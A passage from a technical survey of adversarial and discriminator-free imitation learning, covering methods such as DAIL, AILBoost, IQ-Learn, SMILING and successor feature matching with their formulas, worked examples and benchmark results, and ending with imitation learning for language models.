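Chirra and colleagues left the discriminator alone and searched for a better reward assignment function. They started with the formulas of GAIL, AIRL, FAIRL and GAIL-heuristic. In each round, the language model GPT-4.1-mini received pairs of formulas with their scores and wrote new ones as code. The researchers trained an agent with each new formula and measured the Wasserstein distance between its trajectories and the expert's. The formulas with the smallest distances formed the next generation. The search tested 200 candidates in three hours on one MinAtar game, SpaceInvaders. The best was

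r(ℓ) = ½ sigmoid(ℓ) (tanh(ℓ) + 1),

which equals sigmoid(ℓ) · sigmoid(2ℓ). Using it in the standard training loop gives Discovered Adversarial Imitation Learning (DAIL).

| Logit ℓ | GAIL's reward | DAIL's reward |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.13 | 0.002 |
| −1 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.31 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 2.13 | 0.86 |

On SpaceInvaders, DAIL reduced the distance to the expert's trajectories by 20% compared with GAIL and raised the normalised return by 12.5%. Chirra and colleagues then tested it on two other MinAtar games and on five MuJoCo tasks in Brax, a fast physics simulator, with ten demonstrations per task and 16 random seeds. DAIL beat all four starting formulas on every summary measure for MinAtar. On Brax it had the best mean score, but its median was slightly below AIRL's. It also beat GAIL on SpaceInvaders when the agents were trained with a reinforcement-learning algorithm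 that the search had not used.

Chirra and colleagues attribute DAIL's steadier training to a reward that stays between 0 and 1 and is almost zero for logits below about −1.8, which they associate with near-random behaviour. Most visited pairs had log ratios between −1 and 0, where DAIL's reward still has a useful slope. GAIL gives poor behaviour noticeably more reward, which they think makes its training signal noisier. Consistent with this, DAIL's agents ended training with less random policies, much like agents trained on the true reward. The bound cannot be the whole explanation, because the full formula did better than either of its two factors alone, even though all three stay between 0 and 1.

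The formula also reduces the incentive to prolong episodes. In the earlier corridor example, the discriminator gives waiting a 13% chance of being expert behaviour. Under DAIL, waiting forever earns 0.03 and going straight to the charger earns 0.48, so the robot no longer prefers to wait. If the discriminator made a larger error and gave waiting a 40% chance, waiting would earn 1.23 and the robot would prefer it again. DAIL also doesn't help an agent that starts far from the expert, because its reward is even flatter there than GAIL's.

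Chirra and colleagues write that their formula does not correspond to a valid f-divergence and so has no theoretical guarantee. The variational bound does supply a divergence, however. For a reward r that increases with u = ρ_E/ρ_π, the function

f(u) = u ∫₁ᵘ r(t)/t² dt

satisfies f(1) = 0 and u f′(u) − f(u) = r(u). Its second derivative is r′(u)/u, which is never negative, so f is convex. With an ideal discriminator, DAIL's objective is therefore smallest when the agent matches the expert. What remains unproved is that training gets there.

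Before DAIL, Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2020) had already used a bounded reward in *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They took D itself as the reward and multiplied it by a score for how likely a state-action pair is to lie in the expert's support. This removes most of the reward where the discriminator has little expert data and is least reliable. The method depends on a good estimate of the support, which is hard to obtain from very few demonstrations.

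### Smaller steps and averages over past agents

Changing the update schedule addresses the problem of an out-of-date reward. Small policy steps also help. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a simpler successor to TRPO, encourages them by removing the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion in one update. As in the game xy, small steps slow the circling but do not damp it.

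Boosting instead changes what the discriminator compares with the expert. DAC trains it on a replay buffer of old and new data but deploys only the newest policy. Chang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting*, keep the old policies and deploy a weighted mixture that picks one policy for each episode. After every round, the mixture's occupancy measure becomes

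ρ_mix ← (1 − α) ρ_mix + α ρ_new.

Giving the stored data the same weights removes the mismatch, because the buffer then represents the deployed mixture. The new policy's reward is log(ρ_E/ρ_mix), which is high wherever the mixture visits less often than the expert does.

Suppose the expert at the junction turns left 90% of the time, the mixture starts at 50%, and α = 0.1. At first the best new policy always turns left, and after 16 rounds the mixture turns left 91% of the time. The best new policy then always turns right, which lowers the mixture's share of left turns to 82%. A mixture can thus come close to the expert even if none of its members does, but with a fixed α it keeps fluctuating around the expert's 90%.

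The method, called AILBoost, outperformed DAC on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control tasks, with both state measurements and camera images. With state measurements, it also outperformed ValueDICE, and it performed competitively when trained on a single expert trajectory. Its drawback is that it must store many policies and choose among them.

Mirror descent addresses noisy estimates of the expert. Han, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation via Mirror Descent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set the agent a target between its current policy π_t and the latest estimate π̂_E of the expert's policy. With a KL divergence, the target is

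π_{t+1}(a|s) ∝ π̂_E(a|s)^η π_t(a|s)^{1−η}.

If the agent turns left half the time and a poor estimate of the expert's rate is 99%, a step of η = 0.2 moves the target only to 71%. Later estimates can correct the error.

Han and colleagues prove that the divergence from the best available policy falls as 1/T over T updates if the step size at update t is proportional to 1/t. The proof assumes that the agent's trajectories cover every state and that the divergences are bounded, which rules out policies with near-zero action probabilities. Averaging over many updates reduces random errors but cannot correct an estimate that is always wrong in the same direction. In MuJoCo experiments, their method beat earlier adversarial methods in 30 of 32 configurations.

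### A comparison of half a million agents

Most of these studies changed one component and kept the other settings fixed, which can favour whichever method suits those settings. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) varied more than 50 choices at once and trained over 500,000 agents. They used five MuJoCo locomotion tasks and three tasks in which a simulated robot hand turns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. Trained agents supplied demonstrations for all eight tasks, and people supplied a second set for the door and hammer tasks. Each dataset had 11 trajectories, and the researchers kept every twentieth state-action pair from each trajectory.

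They first chose all settings at random, then removed the clearly bad options and repeated the experiment. For each option, they compared the 95th percentile of performance, which is roughly what someone could expect after trying 13 random configurations. The score averaged returns over all of training, so both fast learning and good final behaviour raised it.

Spectral normalisation was the best regulariser overall. Gradient penalties, dropout (which randomly switches off parts of the network) and weight decay (which shrinks its weights) all came close. On the four easiest locomotion tasks, agents did very well without an explicit regulariser. Scaling the observations often mattered more than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement-learning algorithm, and the best scaling differed between tasks.

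These results contradict the claim that off-policy GAIL needs a gradient penalty. Blondé and colleagues replied that dropout and weight decay also limit the discriminator's slope indirectly. Their reply does not explain the runs with no regulariser. Those runs worked best when the discriminator's learning rate was 100 to 300 times lower than the agent's, and Orsini and colleagues suspect that this slow learning acted as a regulariser. In contrast, the convergence proof by Chen and colleagues requires the policy to change much more slowly than the reward. Learning rates for different networks are not directly comparable, but the proof is evidently a poor guide to these settings.

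Human demonstrations changed several of the rankings:

| Choice | Demonstrations from trained agents | Demonstrations from people |
|---|---|---|
| Best reward | AIRL's | GAIL's |
| Discriminator input | States and actions | States only |
| Discriminator size | Mattered little | Smaller was better |
| Need for regularisation | Lower | Higher |

Orsini and colleagues suggest several reasons. People may pause to think before acting, and they could stop when they judged the task complete, while the agent had to continue for exactly 200 steps. The agent may therefore have had to make the same movements at a different speed, which would make the recorded actions misleading. It probably could not match the demonstrations exactly, and the researchers suspect that GAIL's bounded divergence works better in this case than the reverse KL divergence behind AIRL. The results with human demonstrations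 come from only two tasks, but they cast doubt on the common practice of testing only on demonstrations from trained agents.

As described earlier, Chirra and colleagues' later results for FAIRL and AIRL agree with the 2021 study, but the regularisers ranked differently in their MinAtar tests. The table shows average scores on three games, where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

| Regulariser | GAIL | DAIL |
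|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Weight decay | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Bonus for uncertain outputs | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.73 | 0.85 |

Spectral normalisation was by far the worst choice for GAIL. One possible reason is that MinAtar's images consist of zeros and ones. Moving a ball by one cell changes two of these values, so the two images are 1.41 apart and a 1-Lipschitz logit can differ by at most 1.41 between them. The regularisers' settings also came from the 2021 study, which had tuned them for other tasks. In the table, GAIL without a regulariser scored as well as DAIL with its usual gradient penalty, which weakens the case for DAIL too.

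Orsini and colleagues found almost no benefit from replaying expert transitions to the agent, but Ren and colleagues later obtained clear gains by building policy search around such data.

### Why discriminators remain in use

Ho and Ermon's results showed that discriminators can work with very little expert data. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the changing reward, which keeps directing the agent towards state-action pairs it visits less often than the expert. Discriminators have the clearest advantage over cloning when the recordings are sparse or lack actions.

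Demonstrations for humanoid robots usually lack actions. Motion capture records how a person moves but not the motor commands that would make a robot move the same way, so behavioural cloning cannot use it directly. A discriminator can still use it by comparing states alone, as AMP's does.

Meta Motivo, a controller for a simulated humanoid, uses a discriminator in this way. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) introduced its training method, FB-CPR, which trains a single policy that takes a list of numbers z specifying the task. Two networks, F and B, learn to predict which states the policy will visit for each z, so that F(s,a,z)·B(s′) indicates how often the policy will reach s′ after taking action a in state s. Without further training, a user can make the humanoid reach a pose by setting z to B(pose), or pursue a new reward function r by setting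 z to the average of B(s)r(s) over stored states.

A humanoid exploring without demonstrations rarely produces useful movements, so FB-CPR trains a discriminator on pairs of a state and a z. For a recorded motion, z is the average of B over its states. The agent gets reward when its movement for a given z resembles recorded motion with a similar z, which encourages it to learn the whole range of recorded behaviour instead of one movement.

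Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, brought this approach to a real robot, the Unitree G1, which has 29 controlled joints. They trained in simulation on 40 motions, each several minutes long, and varied the robot's masses and the friction so that the policy would tolerate differences in the real world. The policy maximises

F(s,a,z)·z + λ_D Q_D(s,a,z) + λ_R Q_R(s,a,z),

where Q_D predicts future discriminator rewards and Q_R predicts penalties for unsafe behaviour such as reaching a joint's limit. The main text gives the discriminator reward as D/(1−D), the forward KL reward from an earlier section, but the algorithm listing uses its logarithm, which is AIRL's reward. The resulting policy tracked motions, reached poses and followed new reward functions on the robot without retraining.

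These successes do not show how much the discriminator itself contributed. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) reports a score of 192 for FB-CPR on one crawling task and 26 for the same approach without a discriminator. But FB-CPR also had human motion data and learned online, while the plain method normally learns from a fixed dataset. Other humanoid controllers work without a discriminator. *Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2025) describes MaskedMimic and HOVER, which use distillation, training a policy to copy another policy while part of the goal is hidden.

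When expert actions are available, a discriminator can work alongside cloning. In *FM-IRL*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a discriminator from a flow-matching model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data. The discriminator's output depends on whether a state-action pair fits what the model has learned about the expert better than what it has learned about the agent. They warn that such an expressive discriminator can easily overfit, so they also pull the agent towards actions that the model generates. In a 2026 successor, *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher*, the model generates actions for the states the agent visits. Across six robot tasks, this method beat strong baselines and performed better with noisy or scarce demonstrations. Using only the reward or only the generated actions worked less well.

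## Imitation without a discriminator

Regularisers, smaller steps and better reward formulas all leave a discriminator in the training loop. Other methods replace it with a fixed reward, a value function, a regression or a subtraction. Some remove the min-max game, others remove the need for coverage, and a few mainly move one of these problems to another part of the method.

### SQIL's fixed rewards

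Soft Q imitation learning (SQIL), which Reddy, Dragan and Levine published in 2020, replaces the discriminator with a fixed reward of 1 for every expert transition and 0 for every agent transition. An off-policy algorithm then learns the Q-function from both sets of transitions, so high values spread back along the expert's path and the agent learns to return to it.

As Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Diffusing States and Matching Scores*, these rewards penalise a good agent, because its own copies of the expert's behaviour earn 0. Suppose the expert always goes forward from A, and training draws equal numbers of expert and agent transitions there. While the agent always waits, every "forward" transition comes from the expert, so going forward earns 1. Once the agent also always goes forward, half of those transitions earn 0 and the average drops to ½. The correct action therefore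 loses value just as the agent learns it, and performance can fall sharply.

When SQIL samples expert and agent data equally, a state-action pair's average reward is ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π), which is the ideal discriminator's output D. SQIL gets this reward without training a discriminator, but the reward still changes as the agent's behavior changes. It stays between 0 and 1 even if the expert and agent visit different pairs, so SQIL needs no coverage to keep it finite.

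### IQ-Learn: from rewards to value functions

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, start from the usual game, in which a reward r tries to separate the expert from the best policy for that reward. They then use the soft Bellman equations in reverse, so that a value function Q implies a reward:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)], with V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a).

The best policy for this reward is already known: π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)). The inner search for a policy disappears, leaving one maximisation over Q:

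max_Q { E_{ρ_E}[ φ(r(s,a)) ] − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)] }

Here φ is a concave function that regularises the reward. A common choice is φ(x) = x − αx², which penalises large rewards and makes the objective match a χ² divergence. Garg and colleagues prove that the objective is concave in Q. With this φ, their result requires implied rewards to be below 1/(2α), a condition that holds at the solution.

The regulariser does more work than its role suggests. Along the expert's own trajectories, V(s) − γV(s′) adds up to the starting value, so with exact data the objective equals

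E_{ρ_E}[log π(a|s)] − α E_{ρ_E}[r(s,a)²].

The first term is behavioural cloning. Only the penalty depends on the transitions.

That penalty also causes trouble when transitions are random. It squares the implied reward, which depends on an average over next states, but a recorded transition shows only one next state. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 4 with probability 0.1 and otherwise to a state worth 0. With γ = 0.9 and Q = 0.36, the implied reward is exactly zero. Single transitions give 0.36 or −3.24, whose average square is 1.17. Training can reduce this false penalty by making V flatter than it should be. Wu and colleagues list random transitions as a known weakness of IQ-Learn, along with tasks such as mazes, where the value function is more complicated than the reward.

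IQ-Learn removes the min-max game when actions are discrete. With continuous actions, the sum in V becomes an integral that is usually intractable, so the method trains a separate policy and again alternates between updating the policy and the Q-function. IQ-Learn still has the coverage requirement, because the best implied reward, (1 − ρ_π/ρ_E)/(2α), is minus infinity for any state-action pair that the agent visits and the expert never does.

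### LS-IQ's bounded regularisation

Al-Hafez and colleagues remove that infinity in *LS-IQ* (2023) by averaging the squared penalty over an equal mixture of expert and agent pairs. With penalty weight c, the best reward becomes

r(s,a) = (1/c) · (ρ_E − ρ_π)/(ρ_E + ρ_π),

which always lies between −1/c and 1/c. In the corridor, the hesitant agent's waiting earns −1/c and each of the expert's pairs earns 0.048/c. The corresponding χ² divergence is bounded too, so neither distribution has to cover the other.

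Completing the square shows that the same reward is the least-squares fit to labels of 1/c on expert pairs and −1/c on agent pairs. This explains the link to SQIL that Al-Hafez and colleagues found, even though SQIL did not come from a distribution-matching objective.

Al-Hafez and colleagues also found that IQ-Learn has a reward bias, which they corrected by changing how the method converts Q into rewards. Their algorithm clips its training targets and gives expert pairs a fixed target for Q. It outperformed strong baselines, especially when the demonstrations lacked actions and a separate model had to predict them. They leave open why the fixed target is so important for stability and how much bias it adds.

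### Why AIRL may not be adversarial

At the junction in an earlier section, a fixed GAIL-style reward kept pushing the agent left after it had matched the expert. Arenz and Neumann address this problem in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*. They compare the expert with the agent's previous policy and add a penalty for moving away from that policy. This gives an upper bound on KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E) that is exact at the previous policy, so

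KL(new) ≤ bound(new) ≤ bound(old) = KL(old).

Any policy that lowers the bound also lowers the true divergence, or at least does not raise it, however far it moves.

The junction is a one-step task, so the bound is exact there. The agent starts at 50–50 and maximises

E_π[log(π_E/π_old)] − KL(π‖π_old).

The solution is proportional to π_old · (π_E/π_old), which is π_E. One full optimisation takes the agent to 90% left turns. Without the penalty, the same rewards would take it to 100%.

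AIRL includes this penalty because its discriminator contains the policy. After training, the discriminator's logit f − log π_old equals log(π_E/π_old) at the junction, so f = log π_E. The policy update keeps f fixed, but the term −log π changes with the agent's policy π, so the average reward is −KL(π‖π_E) for every policy, not just the old one. Arenz and Neumann conclude that an AIRL update only has to improve the policy under the current reward, whereas adversarial methods need small steps.

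The argument removes the saddle point from the analysis, but the algorithm still needs a discriminator, which must be retrained after each policy update. The guarantee assumes that this discriminator is optimal. Reverse KL also still requires the expert's distribution to cover the agent's. Arenz and Neumann's offline version outperformed behavioral cloning and ValueDICE in simulated robot tasks. It seemed to work best with many policy and discriminator updates per iteration, as expected if large steps are safe.

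### SMILING and the diffusion score divergence

Wu and colleagues' method, SMILING, replaces classification with the regression used to train diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. SMILING compares scores. A score is the gradient of a log-density, ∇ log p(x), and it points towards more probable values of x. For a Gaussian with mean m and variance σ², the score is −(x − m)/σ². The normalising constant does not depend on x, so its gradient is zero and a score model does not have to estimate it.

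The method gradually adds noise to a state s:

s_t = e^(−t) s + √(1 − e^(−2t)) ε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise.

Let P be the agent's distribution of states and Q the expert's, with P_t and Q_t their noisy versions. The diffusion score divergence is

D_DS(P,Q) = E[ ‖∇log P_t(s_t) − ∇log Q_t(s_t)‖² ],

averaged over the agent's states, the noise, and times t between 0 and T.

For example, suppose the agent's and expert's positions follow Gaussians with variance 1 whose means are a distance a apart. At time t, the scores differ by e^(−t)a everywhere, so the divergence is a²(1 − e^(−2T))/(2T). This divergence quadruples when a doubles, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence levels off at log 2 as a grows.

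Wu and colleagues present this measure as neither an f-divergence nor an integral probability metric. It is nevertheless closely related to reverse KL. Under this noise process, the KL divergence shrinks at a rate equal to the squared score difference, so

T · D_DS(P,Q) = KL(P‖Q) − KL(P_T‖Q_T).

With exact scores, the divergence is therefore infinite if the agent visits states that the expert never visits. SMILING's theory excludes this case by assuming that scores change smoothly. In practice, the smallest noise level is above zero, which keeps the divergence finite. Larger noise levels provide a slope far from the expert, as in NEAR.

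#### The algorithm

SMILING first trains a score model g_E on the expert's states, once. It then repeats three steps:

1. Collect states from the current agent and add them to the states from all earlier agents.
2. Fit a second score model, g, to this collection.
3. Use reinforcement learning to find a policy that minimises the cost

c(s) = E[ ‖g_E(s_t,t) − n‖² − ‖g(s_t,t) − n‖² ].

The target n = −ε/√(1 − e^(−2t)) is the known noise ε, negated and rescaled. The agent is penalized for visiting a state if the expert's model predicts n less accurately there than the agent's model does.

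#### Why subtracting two scores fails

A simpler cost would be ‖g_E − g‖², but small errors in g can cause large errors in that cost. Suppose the expert's score at some noisy state is 10 and the agent's is 0, but g estimates the agent's score as 0.1. The squared difference is then 98.01 instead of 100, so an error of 0.1 in the score causes an error of 1.99 in the cost. The error in the cost grows with the gap between the two scores, which has no upper limit.

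Replacing the agent's score with n makes the average squared difference too large by n's variance, even though n equals the score on average. If the variance is 4, the average of (10 − n)² is 104 instead of 100. SMILING's second regression measures this excess as the average of (0.1 − n)², which is 4.01. Subtracting it gives 99.99, so the remaining error is only 0.01, the square of the 0.1 error in g.

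This is still formally a min-max game, since the best g maximises the expected cost that the agent tries to minimise. But fitting g is only an ordinary regression on the agent's states, with targets that do not depend on the expert, so g cannot saturate by separating two datasets. The agent's score model still needs refitting as the agent changes. In the experiments, Wu and colleagues updated it as often as they updated DAC's discriminator, once per 1,000 reinforcement-learning steps.

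#### Guarantees

With N expert states, a finite class G of score models and a task of H steps, the agent's extra cost is at most on the order of

√(σ² log|G| / N) + H log|G| / N,

where σ² is the smaller of two variances, those of the expert's total cost and the agent's. Earlier bounds for comparable methods grow as H√(log|G|/N). With 1,000 score models, 5,000 expert states and almost no variance, the new rate is 0.14% of the largest possible cost and the old one 3.7%, ignoring constants.

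The bound applies to a mixture of all the policies from training. It assumes that G contains every policy's true score and that reinforcement learning nearly solves each task. It therefore doesn't cover the search for the expert's states.

#### Results on humanoids

Wu and colleagues used three tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and three from HumanoidBench, a set of whole-body tasks for a simulated humanoid. Each dataset contained the states from five expert episodes, 5,000 in total, but no actions. The HumanoidBench experts scored 794 for sitting, 914 for crawling and 879 for walking between poles.

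After 3 million steps, SMILING came close to the expert at crawling. It also got through the poles, though less steadily than the expert. DAC collapsed on both tasks. No method matched the expert at sitting, but SMILING learned fastest. On humanoid walking in the DeepMind suite, SMILING approached the expert with 5,000 states, while DAC needed 25,000.

DAC was the fairest baseline because it used the same reinforcement-learning algorithm, network size and learning rate as SMILING, although those settings may not be the best ones for a discriminator. On Cheetah Run, DAC learned faster at first, then oscillated after 2 million steps and fell behind. The other comparisons are weaker because DiffAIL's weights diverged on all four humanoid tasks, and because on HumanoidBench, IQ-Learn ran on SAC, a standard off-policy algorithm, while SMILING and DAC used the newer DreamerV3.

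### Successor feature matching

If rewards are weighted sums of features, the adversary's best move has a simple formula. Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, use it to return to Abbeel and Ng's objective. The successor features ψ(s,a) are the expected discounted totals of the state features φ after taking action a in state s. Let ψ_E and ψ_π be the expert's and agent's totals from the start. Among weight vectors of a fixed length, the one that best exposes the agent's shortfall points in the direction

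w = ψ_E − ψ_π.

For example, if the expert's totals are (3, 1) and the agent's are (1, 2), then w = (2, −1). Each unit of the first feature adds 2 to the reward, and each unit of the second subtracts 1. Following this reward reduces ‖ψ_E − ψ_π‖², which is a single function of the policy, so training doesn't require solving a game.

The method also avoids part of the delay described earlier, in which a value function still predicts old rewards. Because Q(s,a) = ψ(s,a)·w, a new w changes every value immediately, though the estimate of ψ can still lag behind the policy.

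The method uses no density ratio, so neither the expert's distribution nor the agent's has to cover the other. But the features must be able to express the expert's true reward, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still has to explore to find the expert's states.

They tested the method on ten DeepMind Control tasks, using one state-only demonstration, 1 million steps and ten seeds. The three baselines below are all adversarial and use only states. MM is moment matching with a Jensen–Shannon discriminator, and GAIfO is a version of GAIL that compares state transitions.

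| Task | OPOLO | MM | GAIfO | Successor features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 748 | 782 | 777 | 649 |
| Cheetah Walk | 919 | 896 | 885 | 945 |
| Quadruped Jump | 199 | 489 | 506 | 799 |
| Quadruped Run | 292 | 434 | 289 | 672 |
| Quadruped Stand | 379 | 752 | 805 | 942 |
| Quadruped Walk | 392 | 845 | 656 | 760 |
| Walker Flip | 914 | 249 | 544 | 857 |
| Walker Run | 706 | 497 | 691 | 654 |
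| Walker Stand | 846 | 574 | 810 | 909 |
| Walker Walk | 739 | 725 | 793 | 917 |

Successor feature matching had the best average on six of the ten tasks, and an adversarial method had the best on the other four. Successor feature matching's normalised return was 16% higher overall, and it depended less on the reinforcement-learning algorithm. When Jain and colleagues replaced TD7 with the older TD3, its score on Quadruped Run rose slightly to 706, while MM's fell from 434 to 107.

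The results depend on the features, and the best features came from a model that predicts the next state. On Quadruped Jump, features that estimate the travel time between states scored only 102. Adversarially trained features did better than the default features on Quadruped Run and Quadruped Walk.

### Recovering a reward by classification and regression

The remaining two methods recover a reward in separate stages, without alternating between reward and policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) starts from the fact that log π_E(a|s) is itself a reward that explains the expert. Choosing among the other explanations requires an assumption, such as that doing nothing earns zero. In general, the user specifies a reference policy μ and its average reward g(s) in each state. The method, GenPQR, then works as follows:

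1. Estimate log π_E(a|s) with a classifier.
2. Use repeated regression to solve Q(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) − g(s) + γ E[Q(s′,a′)], where μ chooses a′.
3. Compute r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Σ_a′ μ(a′|s) Q(s,a′) + g(s).

Suppose the corridor has only cells A and C, and C allows one action. We know that waiting in A earns 0 and staying in C earns 1, but not that going forward from A earns −0.5. With γ = 0.9, an expert that values entropy goes forward from A 59% of the time, so the log-probabilities are −0.521 for going forward and −0.902 for waiting. Solving for the actions with known rewards gives Q = −9.02 for waiting in A and Q = −10 for staying in C. For going forward, Q = −0.521 + 0.9 × (−10) = −9.52. The recovered reward for going forward is −9.52 + 9.02 = −0.50, even though the expert prefers that action.

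This procedure has no min-max game, but it needs coverage and states the conditions explicitly. The expert must take each action that μ takes with sufficient probability. The data must cover the states that μ visits in the long run, and those states must cover the next states in the data. A number C_cov multiplies the largest density ratios for the three conditions. Errors in the estimated policy then grow by a factor of up to

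√C_{μ/π} · (1 + γ√C_cov / (1 − γ)),

where C_{μ/π} is the largest ratio of μ to the expert's policy. With γ = 0.9 and C_cov = 100, the bracket alone is 91. The user can reduce these ratios by choosing a μ that favours common actions. A nearly deterministic expert remains difficult, because the log-probabilities of its rare actions are hard to estimate.

The experiments compared GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier method that relies on a single reference action, in a synthetic environment over 100 seeds. With 200 trajectories and a rare reference action, GenPQR's mean squared reward error was 0.91 and DeepPQR's was 2.60. With 2,500 trajectories and a common reference action, the errors were closer, at 0.60 and 0.70. Both methods used a policy estimate from AIRL, so these comparisons still involved a discriminator. In a separate test with cloned policies and extra reward data, GenPQR's error was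 0.21 and DeepPQR's was 2.25.

These tests measure reward recovery, not imitation. If the environment stays the same, log π_E already ranks policies correctly, so the extra steps matter only when the transitions or discount change, or when someone wants to interpret the reward.

### Sequential value recovery with Q-score matching

Continuous actions allow another shortcut. Under maximum entropy, log π_E(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), and V does not depend on the action. The expert policy's score with respect to actions therefore equals the slope of Q. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, obtain this score by training a diffusion model on the expert's actions. Their method, LFIRL, has three stages:

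1. Fit Q so that its slope matches the score and expert actions rank above nearby alternatives, then estimate V by regression.
2. Add an offset b(s) to Q and V in each state, because slopes over actions cannot reveal it.
3. Fit a reward to Q(s,a) − γV(s′).

The freedom to choose the offset is the same as in potential-based shaping. LFIRL uses an offset that keeps the implied rewards small and assigns zero value to absorbing states. This choice is a convention, so the demonstrations still do not determine the reward uniquely.

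The table compares LFIRL with eight baselines, using five runs per method. DRAIL and DIFO are adversarial methods with diffusion-based discriminators, ML-IRL fits rewards by maximum likelihood, and CLARE learns rewards offline. Correlations are Pearson correlations with the true reward.

| Task | LFIRL, hours | Fastest baseline, hours | LFIRL, correlation | Best baseline, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
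| Small maze | 0.43 | 1.38 (AIRL) | 0.83 | 0.78 (ML-IRL) |
| Medium maze | 1.07 | 2.65 (DRAIL) | 0.76 | 0.74 (DRAIL) |
| Large maze | 1.80 | 3.05 (DRAIL) | 0.84 | 0.77 (AIRL) |
| Kitchen | 1.87 | 3.33 (DRAIL) | 0.67 | 0.63 (ML-IRL) |
| Pushing a block | 0.62 | 1.57 (AIRL) | 0.72 | 0.83 (DIFO) |
| Turning a pen | 1.71 | 3.79 (CLARE) | 0.79 | 0.78 (ML-IRL) |

LFIRL was consistently faster, but its lead in reward quality was often small, and it did not lead on every task. DIFO did better at pushing a block, and DRAIL ranked rewards slightly better in the medium maze. The time comparison also favours LFIRL because LFIRL outputs only a reward. Training an agent on that reward takes a separate run of reinforcement learning, whereas AIRL trains an agent in the same run.

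LFIRL removes the loop but depends heavily on coverage, because it needs many expert actions close together to estimate slopes. Its performance fell when Chen and colleagues used half or a quarter of the demonstrations. It is also sensitive to its settings. In the small maze, agents trained on its reward succeeded 98% of the time with the default margin between expert and nearby actions, but only 57% when the margin was halved and 61% when it was doubled.

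### Comparing the evidence

The same method can perform very differently in different studies. Garg and colleagues reported that IQ-Learn, which has no discriminator, beat earlier methods on Atari games by a factor of three to seven and could learn offline from a single demonstration. Jain and colleagues also tested it with one demonstration, and it scored 1 on Cheetah Run and 25 on Walker Walk. GAIfO, an adversarial method, scored 777 and 793, although it did not have access to the expert's actions and IQ-Learn did. A discriminator-free method can therefore be much less reliable than an adversarial one outside the tasks its designers chose.

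The strongest results for imitation without a discriminator, from SMILING and successor feature matching, come from state-only demonstrations by trained agents in episodes of exactly 1,000 steps. Neither study tested human demonstrations, which Orsini and colleagues found changed which adversarial settings worked best. When trained on a single recorded human motion, AMP, which uses a discriminator, tracked poses more accurately than NEAR, which does not.

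## Discriminators in training language and image models

Developers usually apply imitation learning to a language or image model after pretraining, when it can already produce fluent text or plausible pictures. This greatly reduces some of the problems from the earlier sections, but it also makes cloning harder to outperform.

### Text as a decision process

In text generation, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word. The transition appends that token to the text, so it is known and deterministic. The probability of an answer y to a prompt x is the product of its token probabilities:

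π(y|x) = Π_t π(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

Supervised fine-tuning, the standard way to train on expert answers, maximises the logarithm of this product. It is behavioural cloning under another name.

Planning is simpler in text generation because the agent does not have to learn the transitions. Because the transitions are deterministic, the likelihood and min-max losses for a reward also agree on any dataset. But the agent has less to learn from interaction. A robot that drifts off course can learn to return, whereas only one sequence of tokens leads to each text, so an agent that writes a wrong word cannot return to the expert's text.

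Coverage is also easier for language models. A language model gives every token some probability, so the agent always covers the expert in the strict sense. The density ratio can still be enormous, because the agent is very unlikely to write any one long answer word for word. But a pretrained model often writes answers similar to the expert's, so a discriminator can compare the two from the start.

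Most recent methods score a complete answer once instead of scoring each token. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) writes GAIL's objective in this form, with prompt-answer pairs in place of state-action pairs. Because the agent collects the reward only once, an always-positive reward no longer automatically favours long answers. Many of these methods use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GRPO has no value function, so it avoids the delay that an outdated value function causes.

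### Likelihood with a penalty

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared cloning, GAIL and IQ-Learn on language models, including T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters. Their version of IQ-Learn minimises

E_{ρ_E}[ −log π(a|s) + λ( V(s) + log π(a|s) − γV(s′) )² ].

The first term is the cloning loss, and the second is IQ-Learn's penalty on the implied reward, weighted by λ. Text has deterministic transitions and discrete tokens, so the method avoids both the false penalties and the min-max game described earlier.

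IQ-Learn scored slightly higher than cloning on summarisation and school mathematics and gave noticeably more varied answers. Cloning overfitted on the smallest summarisation datasets, but IQ-Learn did not. Adding the agent's own samples barely improved accuracy in mathematics, though it increased variety. Wulfmeier and colleagues attribute the small gain in accuracy to the agent's inability to undo its mistakes.

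GAIL was harder to use because it had to start from a cloned T5 model and keep a likelihood term in its loss, and it was very difficult to stabilise on PaLM2, a newer model family. For the smallest T5 model, each GAIL update took 451 milliseconds plus 443 for sampling, compared with 196 for IQ-Learn and 189 for cloning, although cloning used smaller batches.

### Comparing answers in pairs

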